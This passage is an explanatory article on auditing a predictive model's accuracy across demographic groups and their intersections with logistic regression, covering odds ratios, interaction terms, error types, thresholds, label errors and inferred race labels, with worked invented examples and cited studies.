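# Using logistic regression to audit a model's accuracy across demographic groups and their intersections

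## What the audit asks, and the statistics it uses

An accuracy audit checks whether a predictive model is right equally often for different groups of people. For each case in a test set, the auditor has the model's prediction, the true answer and demographic facts about the person, such as sex, age or ethnicity. One way to compare the groups is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for outcomes with two possible values. The auditor marks each prediction as correct or incorrect, then estimates how the probability of a correct prediction varies with group membership, including membership of several groups at once.

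The audit is a form of disaggregated evaluation, which means assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one overall figure. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for this with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system can be 90% accurate on this set while getting every case from the smaller group wrong. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" for such work because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. Many researchers use the word more loosely, for any systematic test of a system's outputs by group.

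### The outcome and the fairness criterion

The audit starts from a correctness indicator, a variable that equals 1 when the model's prediction matches the true answer and 0 when it does not. The average of this variable over a group is the model's accuracy for that group, as Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) define it in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025) used the same coding for large language models. They gave the models demographic profiles of survey respondents in Chile and the United States, had them predict each respondent's vote or opinion on abortion, and examined whose answers the models got right.

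This coding reflects a definition of fairness that Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call overall accuracy equality: the model classifies the same share of cases correctly in every protected group. That share is (a + d)/(a + b + c + d), where a and d count the correct positive and correct negative predictions, and b and c count the two kinds of error. Exact equality is unrealistic in real data. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the usual working version, which requires each group's performance to be within some small distance of the model's overall performance. Choosing that distance requires a judgement about harm and can't be derived from the regression.

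Berk and colleagues report that few analysts use this criterion, because it doesn't distinguish between the two types of error. A gap in performance also doesn't necessarily mean the model is flawed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when data accurately represent a population that contains disparities, even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups. So the audit only measures for which groups the model is more often wrong, and by how much.

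### Why combinations of groups matter

An auditor who compares women with men, and then one ethnic group with another, can still miss the subgroup for which the model performs worst. This argument comes from a legal paper, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), which examined how US courts treated Black women who sued their employers. It introduced the term intersectionality for the combined effect of race and sex discrimination, which the courts had failed to recognize.

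In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court found that the system did not perpetuate past sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women before 1964. It also dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another race case against General Motors, and refused to let them combine the race and sex claims. Comparing workers by sex and race separately did not isolate Black women, so it could not show what had happened to them.

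Statisticians have taken their cue from Crenshaw's statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", but her essay describes a wider range of experiences. She argues that Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, often the combined effects of both, and sometimes discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of the other two. Only this last possibility corresponds to what statisticians call an interaction. An audit that finds no interaction may still have found people who bear two ordinary disadvantages at once, and on Crenshaw's account they have a grievance too.

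The essay also describes a problem that arises in audits of small groups. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court let the plaintiff use statistics only on Black women it considered qualified. That sample was too small to show a disparity, even if the employer had discriminated.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made intersectional comparison prominent in AI evaluation. It tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labelled by gender and skin type. Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% with Microsoft's classifier, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, it was at most 0.8% with any of the three.

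Error rates by gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem. IBM's classifier had an error rate of 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The Face++ results are even closer to the General Motors case. Its error rate was higher for darker-skinned people overall, but darker-skinned men had the lowest rate of any group, 0.7%, so only women had a higher error rate if their skin was darker. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study had prompted the three companies to address the disparities. One later announced that it would stop developing face-based systems, and another that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

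### An invented dataset

The invented dataset below illustrates the statistics with simple numbers. It contains 16,000 predictions about men and women in two groups, A and B. Each row describes one cell, meaning the people who share one combination of attributes.

| Cell | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Odds of a correct prediction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 6,000 | 5,400 | 90% | 9.00 | 2.197 |
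| Women in A | 6,000 | 5,100 | 85% | 5.67 | 1.735 |
| Men in B | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 4.00 | 1.386 |
| Women in B | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% | 2.33 | 0.847 |

The model's overall accuracy is 84.4%. By sex, it is 87.5% for men and 81.3% for women. By group, it is 87.5% for A and 75% for B. Accuracy for women in B is 70%, which is lower than the figure for either sex or either group as a whole.

### From odds to the audit regression

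The odds of a correct prediction are the number of correct predictions for each incorrect one. For men in A, 5,400 correct and 600 incorrect predictions give odds of 9. If p is the probability of a correct prediction, the odds are p/(1 − p). An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. For women in A compared with men in A, it is 5.67/9, or 0.63. An odds ratio of 1 would mean equal accuracy, and a value below 1 means the model is right less often for the group in the numerator. The odds ratio differs from the ratio of accuracies, which here is 85/90, or 0.94.

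Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 when the model is right half the time, positive when it does better and negative when it does worse. Statisticians use them because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so adding several effects to an accuracy of 90% can give an impossible total. Log-odds have no such limits, so any sum of effects converts back into a valid probability. Subtracting log-odds corresponds to dividing odds. For example, 1.735 − 2.197 is −0.463 (calculated before rounding), which is the logarithm of the odds ratio 0.63.

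The audit regression expresses the log-odds of a correct prediction as a sum of such effects. For the invented data it is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × B + β₃ × (woman × B)

where "woman" equals 1 for women and 0 for men, and "B" equals 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in A. The categories coded 0 are the reference groups, against which the coefficients compare the others. Men in A have zeros throughout, so the intercept β₀ is simply their log-odds, 2.197. Abeliuk and colleagues write their regression in the same general form, with a separate intercept for each survey question, since some questions are harder to predict than others.

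The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are main effects, each the term for a single attribute. β₁ is −0.463, the gap in log-odds between women and men in group A, and β₂ is −0.811, the gap between groups B and A among men. Both are measured from the reference cell, men in group A. When the equation contains an interaction term, a main effect is not an average over the whole dataset, so β₁ is not the overall effect of being a woman.

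The coefficient β₃ belongs to the product "woman × B", which equals 1 only for women in B. It measures the interaction, which is how far their log-odds depart from the sum of the separate effects. That sum is 2.197 − 0.463 − 0.811 = 0.924, or an accuracy of 71.6%. Their actual log-odds are 0.847, so β₃ is −0.076. Women in B do slightly worse than expected from the two separate disadvantages, though the size of the shortfall depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points of accuracy.

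Most of the gap between women in B and men in A would therefore exist without any interaction, which auditors often overlook. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) notes that many audits of language models report a combination of attributes as intersectional when it fares worse than each attribute alone. Women in B meet that test at 70%, but they would also meet it at 71.6%. When Rahul and colleagues applied the test to 150 artificial datasets with no interactions, it wrongly flagged an average of 66 out of 738 subgroups. They define an interaction as a departure from the sum of the separate effects, measured on the original scale of the answers rather than in log-odds. They call this a working definition, distinct from the theory's own.

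### What the regression adds to a table

The regression describes the invented data no better than the table does, because its four coefficients reproduce the table's four accuracies exactly. If an auditor has one or two attributes and plenty of cases in every cell, and only needs to report the gaps, a table of accuracies with a margin of error for each is enough. Most readers will also find the table easier to understand.

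The table becomes unwieldy as the number of attributes grows. Himmelreich and colleagues note that n two-valued attributes produce 2ⁿ cells, and they sketch a European audit with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 cells. A regression with only main effects would need 25 coefficients, one for the intercept and one for each category other than the reference groups. It needs fewer because it assumes that the effects add up on the log-odds scale. The auditor can relax this assumption by adding interactions where there are enough data or a good reason to suspect them.

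Considering several attributes together also separates effects that a table by one attribute would mix. If group B were older than group A, and the model did worse on older people, part of the gap between A and B would be due to age. A regression that includes age compares people in A and B of the same age. It cannot separate the effects of two attributes that almost always occur together. Barocas and colleagues describe a face-recognition test in which everyone with glasses is badly lit and everyone badly lit wears glasses, so no analysis of those images will show which causes the errors.

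Regression also pools information across groups, which matters most when a group is small. Herlihy and colleagues tested a model on 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. With six patients, changing one prediction from right to wrong lowers the accuracy by 17 percentage points. A regression also uses data from the other women, the other Hispanic patients and the other people over 80 to estimate the model's accuracy for those six. This estimate is steadier, but it will be wrong to the extent that the model's accuracy for the six differs from what their separate attributes suggest.

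A formal test can help determine whether a model's poor results for Black women simply reflect its poor results for Black people and for women, or whether there is a further problem. A table doesn't test this directly, even with margins of error. Herlihy and colleagues fit one regression with race and gender alone and another that adds their interaction, then test whether the addition improves the fit by more than chance would. Barocas and colleagues recommend regression for intersectional groups partly for such reasons, but warn that the models often rest on strong assumptions about the data. Publishing the plain table beside the regression is an easy safeguard, because readers can then check the coefficients against the counts.

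The model under audit may itself be a logistic regression, so it can be confused with the regressions used to audit it. In the diabetes example, Herlihy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a quarter of the hospital records to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, then used separate regressions to examine how well it performed across race, age and gender. The outcome in the first model is readmission, so a large positive coefficient for age would mean that older patients return more often. An audit regression's outcome is whether the prediction was correct, and a large negative coefficient for age would mean that the model errs more often about older patients. Either can be true without the other. A model that never receives a patient's age can still be less accurate for older patients, and the audit regression works the same way whether the predictions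 come from a logistic regression, a neural network or a doctor.

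## Deciding what counts as a correct prediction

In the invented dataset, the model is wrong about 600 women in group B. The correctness indicator is 0 for all of them, whether the error is a false positive (a positive prediction for someone whose true answer is negative) or a false negative (the reverse). *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that comparing groups on accuracy assumes that a correct negative is as desirable as a correct positive. That assumption fails for predictions of child maltreatment, an example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), because missing a child at risk does more harm than wrongly flagging a child who is safe.

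### How base rates affect accuracy

A group's accuracy also depends on its base rate, the share of its members whose true answer is positive. If the base rate is π, then

accuracy = π × (share of positives classified correctly) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives classified correctly)

where "positives" and "negatives" are people whose true answers are positive and negative. The four invented groups below show how this can mislead an auditor.

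| Group | Base rate | Positives classified correctly | Negatives classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 70% | 95% | 92.5% |
| D | 40% | 70% | 95% | 85% |
| E | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| F | 50% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

In both group C and group D, the model has a 70% chance of being correct for a positive person and a 95% chance for a negative person. Yet the odds of a correct prediction are 12.33 in C and 5.67 in D, so the audit regression gives an odds ratio of 0.46 for D relative to C. The whole gap arises because the model is less accurate for positives and D has a higher proportion of them.

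*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) gives the general rule that groups with equal error rates have equal accuracy only if their base rates are equal, or if the true-positive and false-positive rates sum to one. In the second case, the model is equally accurate on positives and negatives, so a group's base rate doesn't affect its accuracy. C and D are a counterexample to the claim in *Machine learning fairness notions* that equal error rates always bring equal accuracy.

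Groups E and F have the opposite problem. Both have 80% accuracy, so the odds ratio is exactly 1 and increasing the sample size would not reveal a gap. But the model misses 10% of positives in E and 30% in F. If a positive prediction leads to treatment, patients in F who need it go without three times as often as those in E. Accuracy is still equal because the model wrongly flags fewer healthy people in F.

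### Fitting a regression for each kind of error

The simplest remedy is to split the test set by the true answer and fit the audit regression separately to each part. Every incorrect prediction among positives is a false negative, so the group coefficients there compare how often the model misses people, while those among negatives compare how often it wrongly flags people. Comparing C with D gives an odds ratio of 1 in both regressions. For F compared with E, the odds ratio is 0.26 among positives and 3.86 among negatives. Medical statisticians split the data the same way when they pool studies of diagnostic tests. For example, *Metadta*, a command for the statistics program Stata, fits one logistic equation for people with the disease and another for people without it.

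Alternatively, the auditor can keep all the predictions in one regression and let the group effect vary with the true answer:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × F + β₂ × positive + β₃ × (F × positive)

"F" equals 1 for people in F and 0 for people in E, and "positive" equals 1 when the true answer is positive. The coefficient β₁ is the log-odds gap between the groups among negatives, 1.350. The gap among positives is β₁ + β₃, or 1.350 − 2.700 = −1.350. These gaps match the two odds ratios above, and a test of β₃ shows whether the gap differs between positives and negatives. Adding the true answer without the interaction would be enough for C and D, but for E and F the group coefficient would be 0 because the two gaps cancel out.

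A related version from medicine uses the model's prediction as the outcome, rather than whether the prediction was correct. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, regressed the result of a cervical smear test on whether the woman had the disease, her characteristics and the interactions between them. The coefficients have a different meaning in this version. For E and F, the interaction between group and true answer would be 0 and the coefficient for F would be −1.350, meaning that people in F are less likely to receive a positive prediction whatever their true answer. A zero interaction therefore doesn't show that the model treats the two groups equally.

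Elie and Coste's data also show how much accuracy can differ from what matters to patients. They compared 1,320 women attending routine screening, 5% of whom had the disease, with 461 women at a referral clinic, 62% of whom had it. The smear test detected 70% of cases at screening and 93% at the clinic, but it correctly cleared 94% of healthy women at screening and only 60% at the clinic. These figures imply an accuracy of about 93% at screening and 80% at the clinic, so accuracy is lower where the test misses a smaller share of cases. Part of the difference arose because the people reading the smears knew the patients' history. When pathologists read them without that knowledge, the share of healthy women correctly cleared at the clinic rose to 77%.

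Splitting the data leaves each regression with fewer observations. Only 70 of the women at screening had the disease, so the estimate of how many cases the test misses among women is based on those 70. Herlihy and colleagues had the same problem when they tested several measures on their 5,000 hospital patients. Accuracy and the false-positive rate varied clearly with race, age and gender. The false-negative rate showed no detectable variation (p = 0.47), but the margins of error were so wide that they declined to treat this as evidence of equality. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, lists three explanations, all with the same printed output, for when an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small.

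### Matching the measure to the harm

The choice between these regressions depends on what happens to people after a wrong prediction.

| Predictions included | What the group coefficient compares | Example of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | Accuracy | A service is less reliable for one group |
| True answer is positive | False negatives | Patients who will return to hospital miss out on extra care |
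| True answer is negative | False positives | Innocent people become suspects |
| Model's prediction is positive | How often a positive prediction is right | A "high risk" label overstates the risk for one group |

The last two rows can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. COMPAS is a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. According to *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), it wrongly labelled African-American defendants high risk much more often than white defendants, especially younger African-Americans. But its high-risk labels were correct more often for African-American defendants. The creators of COMPAS prefer the second measure. An auditor who chooses a measure after seeing the results could support either side, so it is better to choose one beforehand and explain why.

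In medical imaging, one group can have more false positives but fewer false negatives than another, as with E and F. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The largest contained 357,167 images. One label was "no finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease. For this label, a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy, so the auditor has to be clear about which answer counts as positive.

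Women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 had higher rates of missed illness, and the rate was higher still for Black women. Among women, the rate differed by around 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Groups with more missed illness tended to have fewer false alarms, in which a healthy patient is called ill. These differences would partly cancel in a comparison of accuracy, even though Yang and colleagues consider missed illness the more serious error in screening.

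On 666 images that radiologists had also read, CheXzero matched or outperformed them at detecting three conditions, but its rate of missed illness varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. One weakness is that software extracted the largest dataset's labels from written reports, but the disparities also appeared in datasets that radiologists had labelled directly.

### Scores and thresholds

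Many models produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a positive prediction. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, but not necessarily by the same amount in every group. The correctness indicator therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model. Yang and colleagues chose their threshold to maximize Youden's J, the share of positives classified correctly plus the share of negatives classified correctly, minus one. This gives the two error rates equal weight, although they regard one of the errors as worse.

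The threshold can matter a lot in police face searches. UK forces compare a suspect's image with millions of custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), which tested the system, said a search should return the person's photo if they are in the database, and that no photo should score above the threshold if they are not. At a lower threshold setting, searches that should have returned nobody produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

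The police had raised the threshold because of this bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully argued for reversing the change because it produced fewer potential suspects. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test of a different system, for live video, found a statistically significant imbalance in false positives only at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. An audit at a higher threshold would have missed it. The main regression should use the threshold that applies in practice, and repeating it at nearby thresholds shows whether a small change would create or remove a gap between groups.

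### Several possible answers and graded errors

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correctness indicator equals 1 only for an exact match. Three possible votes allow six kinds of mistake, and the indicator equals 0 for all six. The base-rate problem also remains. If a model predicts votes for one party better than votes for another, it will be more accurate for groups that favor the first party. As before, the auditor can address this by fitting the regression separately for each true answer or by interacting the group with the true answer. Each added answer leaves fewer cases per estimate, so the auditor may have to merge rare answers.

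When the possible answers have an order, the size of the error matters. Suppose a survey respondent chooses 5 on a ten-point left-right scale. Predictions of 6 and 10 are both incorrect, but 6 is much closer. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) uses normalized Earth Mover's Distance, which for a single prediction is the number of steps between the predicted and true answers divided by the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other. The error is 1/9, or 0.11, for a prediction of 6 and 5/9, or 0.56, for a prediction of 10.

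Speech recognition errors also vary in degree. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the auditor counted only perfect transcripts as correct, a transcript with one wrong word out of fifty would be treated the same as one with all fifty wrong. If almost every transcript contained a mistake, the audit regression would then show little difference between groups, even if one group's transcripts had twice as many errors.

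In such cases the auditor can replace the correctness indicator with the size of the error and fit a linear regression, as Herlihy and colleagues do with word error rates. The coefficients are then differences in average error, which are easier to interpret than log-odds. The binary version is still better when the consequence is all-or-nothing. For example, a patient either gets a place in a care program or doesn't, however close the score was to the threshold.

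### Wrong or biased labels

The analysis so far assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in two groups, but 10% of one group's labels are wrong, independently of the model's own errors. The model will match the label when both are right (81% of cases) or both are wrong (1%), so its measured accuracy in that group is 82%. The audit regression would then give that group an odds ratio of 0.51, even though the model is equally accurate in both groups.

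Label errors can also hide a gap if the model has learned to repeat them. Herlihy and colleagues used readmission as a proxy for needing extra care. If people in one group return less often because they find it harder to get to a hospital, the records will understate their need. A model trained on those records will understate it too, and the correctness indicator will count its predictions as correct. Pfohl and colleagues point out that no analysis of the observed data can detect this kind of bias without some knowledge of how it arose.

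*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a partial remedy for biased labels in images where annotators have outlined an object. It looks for labels that conflict with a second model's predictions, then checks whether they are concentrated in one group. The method works for moderate bias, but it becomes less sensitive when the second model learns the same systematic errors or when the groups already differ in ways that cause disagreement. The paper therefore treats its results as signs of possible label bias, not estimates of the true error rate. For an accuracy audit, experts can provide more direct evidence by carefully relabeling a small random sample from each group without seeing the audited model's predictions.

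### Groups that are harder to predict

Even with perfect labels, the available information may predict the outcome better for some people than for others. Suppose that, given this information, the most likely outcome has a probability of 90% for everyone in one group and 70% for everyone in another. No model using the same information can exceed 90% accuracy in the first group or 70% in the second. A model that reaches both limits cannot be made more accurate without better information, yet the audit regression gives an odds ratio of 0.26 for correct predictions in the second group compared with the first.

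Looking at the two error rates separately doesn't remove this problem. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example in which professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have a 10% chance. The best prediction is that every professional will reoffend and no amateur will. In a group of mostly professionals, with a base rate of 83%, this produces a false-positive rate of 53% and a false-negative rate of 1%. In a group of mostly amateurs, with a base rate of 17%, the two rates are swapped. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, because the prediction is right for nine in ten thieves of either type. The error rates differ even though the model applies the same rule to everyone.

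*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses examples like this to argue against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. A risk score is calibrated if, for instance, 30% of the people in each group who are given a 30% risk turn out to be positive. When base rates differ, calibration conflicts with equal false-positive rates. The conflict also arises between men and women, whose base rates in criminal justice differ far more than those of racial groups, according to the paper. Still, wrong predictions harm the thieves who would not have reoffended, and more of them are in the first group. The example shows that the gap is not a flaw in the prediction rule, but it doesn't settle whether an institution should act on such predictions.

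Pfohl and colleagues generalize the point. For them, the best possible model is one that gives the true probability of a positive outcome from the information it receives. What explains its unequal performance depends on how the groups differ:

- The groups may have different characteristics, while people with the same characteristics have the same chance of a positive outcome. The gap then disappears when the auditor compares people with the same characteristics.
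- The groups may differ only in their base rates, with positives looking alike in every group and negatives too. The gap then disappears when the auditor compares people with the same true answer, as it does for C and D, provided the model doesn't use group membership.
- In the other situations, neither comparison is enough. If the model is the best possible one for each group, the gap disappears among people with the same risk score.

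To test these explanations, Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison. The auditor reweights the whole test set until it resembles one group in a chosen respect, calculates the model's performance on it, and subtracts this from the group's actual performance. Reweighting C and D together to a base rate of 10% gives an accuracy of 92.5%, the same as for C, so the difference is zero and base rates explain the gap. When Pfohl and colleagues compared racial and ethnic groups in US census data, people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps in predicting high income than in predicting enrollment in public health insurance.

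A poor model can still show a difference of zero. If it ignores group membership, it makes the same mistakes about everyone with the same characteristics. If it does badly on characteristics that are common in one group, comparing people with the same characteristics will make the gap disappear, even though a better model could have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reporting the weighted comparison alongside the ordinary group results.

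The pattern of errors is another clue. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) splits a group's performance gap into systematic bias and variance. Systematic bias means predictions for the group are consistently too high or too low, which the developer may be able to correct. Greater variance means the errors are more scattered, which may mean the group is harder to predict. An auditor can also train a strong model on the same information and see how well it does for each group, as Abeliuk and colleagues did with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. If the second model does better, the first was below the limit, but if it doesn't, the limit could still be higher than either result.

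### Comparing accuracy with a simple baseline

A baseline shows how much of a model's accuracy simple guessing could achieve. The simplest baseline gives everyone the most common answer, regardless of demographic group. For C and D, that answer is negative, which is right for 90% of people in C and 60% in D. The model's error rate in C is 7.5%, which is 25% lower than the baseline's 10%. In D it is 15%, which is 62.5% lower than the baseline's 40%. The model is less accurate in D than in C, but it improves on the baseline much more in D.

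*Population Fidelity* shows how demanding such a comparison can be. da Silva and colleagues gave language models demographic profiles and had them answer four questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They compared the models' answers with those of real respondents in up to 687 demographic groups from five countries. Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between the two sets of answers, on the scale described above. For every group, the baseline predicted the average distribution of answers across all groups.

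The models' median accuracy was 0.83, while the baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. The baseline matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method of collecting answers. In the other seven, the model beat the baseline by at most 0.036. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did not beat it on any of the four questions.

da Silva and colleagues also express the result as a skill score:

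skill = (model accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means as accurate as the baseline, and a negative score means worse than the baseline. The median was −0.56, so the typical model's error was 56% larger than the baseline's. In 52 combinations, the error was more than twice as large. The comparison is strict because the baseline uses the survey's own answers, which the models did not receive. Even so, high accuracy in this test was not evidence that the models could predict how the groups differed, since a prediction with no differences between groups usually scored higher.

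## Choosing the groups and the people to test on

In the running example, everyone belongs to group A or B and is recorded as a man or a woman. In a real audit, the auditor has to choose the attributes, decide how finely to divide them, and find out who belongs in each group. The auditor also needs test cases that resemble the people the model will serve. Mistakes in these steps can hide an accuracy gap, or create one, before the auditor fits any regression.

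### How finely to divide the groups

US health records often describe Indian and Chinese patients alike as "Asian". Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, examined 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital that let patients report a more specific group. They tested five risk scores on four broad groups (White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian) and on 26 narrower ones. Performance often varied more within a broad group than between the broad groups. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital counted as White, received worse predictions than White patients overall for all three outcomes in the study, which an audit of the broad groups alone would have missed. Even in this dataset, the record held only the broad category for 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients.

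The audit's categories don't have to match the ones the developer used in training. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) trained models with Asian and Pacific Islander people labelled as one group, as two groups or as more than ten, but always measured gaps between the narrowest groups. Training on the narrowest labels did not always produce the smallest gaps.

Auditors often merge small groups into "other", as Herlihy and colleagues point out. Suppose "other" combines 900 people for whom a model is 90% accurate with 100 people for whom it is 60% accurate. The merged accuracy is 87%, almost the same as group A's 87.5%, so the audit regression would show nothing wrong. A "non-white" category can be just as misleading. In *Predicting the onset of internalizing disorders in early adolescence using deep learning*, a model's accuracy at predicting depression was 92.6% for Black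 participants and 79.3% for a similar number of participants of "other races". Merging them into a single non-white category would have hidden this difference behind an accuracy of about 86%.

Some catch-all categories also include people whose race is unknown. One hospital dataset in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) groups Asian and Hispanic patients with those who declined to answer. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025), Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues used records from a children's hospital where "other" covered 38.3% of visits, more than any named race.

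A poor result for a mixed category such as "other" is hard to act on. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reports on four models that predicted which bowel cancer patients would return to hospital after surgery. The models passed a fairness test for Black compared with White patients and failed it only for "other", which made up under 6% of patients and may have included some whose race was recorded incorrectly. It is better to keep the narrow labels and report that a group is small. Some methods can estimate accuracy for very small groups, but none can separate out a group that the auditor has merged into a broader category.

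### Who assigns the labels

People can report their own race or gender, annotators can judge it from a photo or recording, or software can infer it from a name and address. These methods can give different results, and Movva and colleagues cite research in which switching between measures of race changed the size of estimated income disparities. The best choice depends on how the model's errors might arise. A face classifier responds to appearance, so skin type judged from photographs, as in *Gender Shades*, is more suitable than self-reported ethnicity. For a model that uses medical histories, self-reported race is usually better because it doesn't depend on a clerk's impression.

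People can report their group accurately only if the form lists it. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, describes how airport body scanners treat Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar. The operator must select "male" or "female" before each scan, and either choice is likely to trigger an alarm for Costanza-Chock. An audit of false alarms by recorded gender could not reveal this problem, because the records have no category for nonbinary people.

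### Labels inferred from names and addresses

Sometimes the auditor has no recorded labels at all. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have inferred it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sources of census information:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second is the share of people of that race who live in that place. A later version adds first names. Auditors then often assign each person to the most probable race.

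Some of these labels will be wrong, and wrong labels mix the groups. In the running example, true accuracy is 87.5% in A and 75% in B, a gap of 12.5 points. Suppose 20% of the people labelled B really belong to A, and 5% of those labelled A really belong to B. If the labelling errors are unrelated to whether the model is correct, the measured accuracies are

- labelled A: 0.95 × 87.5% + 0.05 × 75% = 86.9%
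- labelled B: 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 87.5% = 77.5%

The measured gap is 9.4 points, which can also be found by multiplying the true gap by 1 − 0.20 − 0.05, or 0.75. The odds ratio for B relative to A rises from 0.43 to 0.52, so the model looks fairer than it is. A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

Labelling errors can instead widen the measured gap if they are related to whether the model is correct. Suppose the error rates are the same, but the model is right about only 60% of the people from A who are labelled B, perhaps because they live in neighborhoods where it performs badly. Accuracy falls to 72% among those labelled B and rises to 88.9% among those labelled A, because that group no longer includes these harder cases. The measured gap is 16.9 points, although the true gap is still 12.5.

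Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in real data. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. They then inferred each voter's race from name and address. Of the voters labelled Black, 21.6% had reported being White, and 10.7% of those labelled White had reported being Black. The table shows how much higher each group's monthly premium was than that of White voters, in dollars.

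| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average for their self-reported race, which removed any link between labelling errors and individual premiums. Every gap shrank, as in the first calculation above. With the actual premiums, inferred race still understated the Asian and Hispanic gaps but overstated the Black one. The method tends to assign people to the race that predominates in their ZIP code, and premiums also depend on ZIP code. Even after adjusting for age, gender and neighborhood income, poverty and unemployment, the Black gap was 1.74 with self-reported race and 2.27 with inferred race. An accuracy audit could have the same problem if the model's accuracy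 varied by neighborhood.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) gives conditions under which inferred labels exaggerate a gap. In an accuracy audit, one such condition would be that the model is right more often about true members of the better-served group whose names and addresses are most typical of that group than about its other members. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race, instead of assigning each person to one, doesn't reliably fix this. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) shows that the weighted estimate is also biased when outcomes depend on race in ways that the other recorded features don't capture. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) found that estimates can also differ widely between methods of inferring group membership.

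The best check is to ask a random sample of people for their own demographic labels and see whether the labelling errors are related to the model's errors. If the law or customers' reluctance prevents this, Xin and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the demographic data and run the comparison without disclosing those data to the company.

### The reference group

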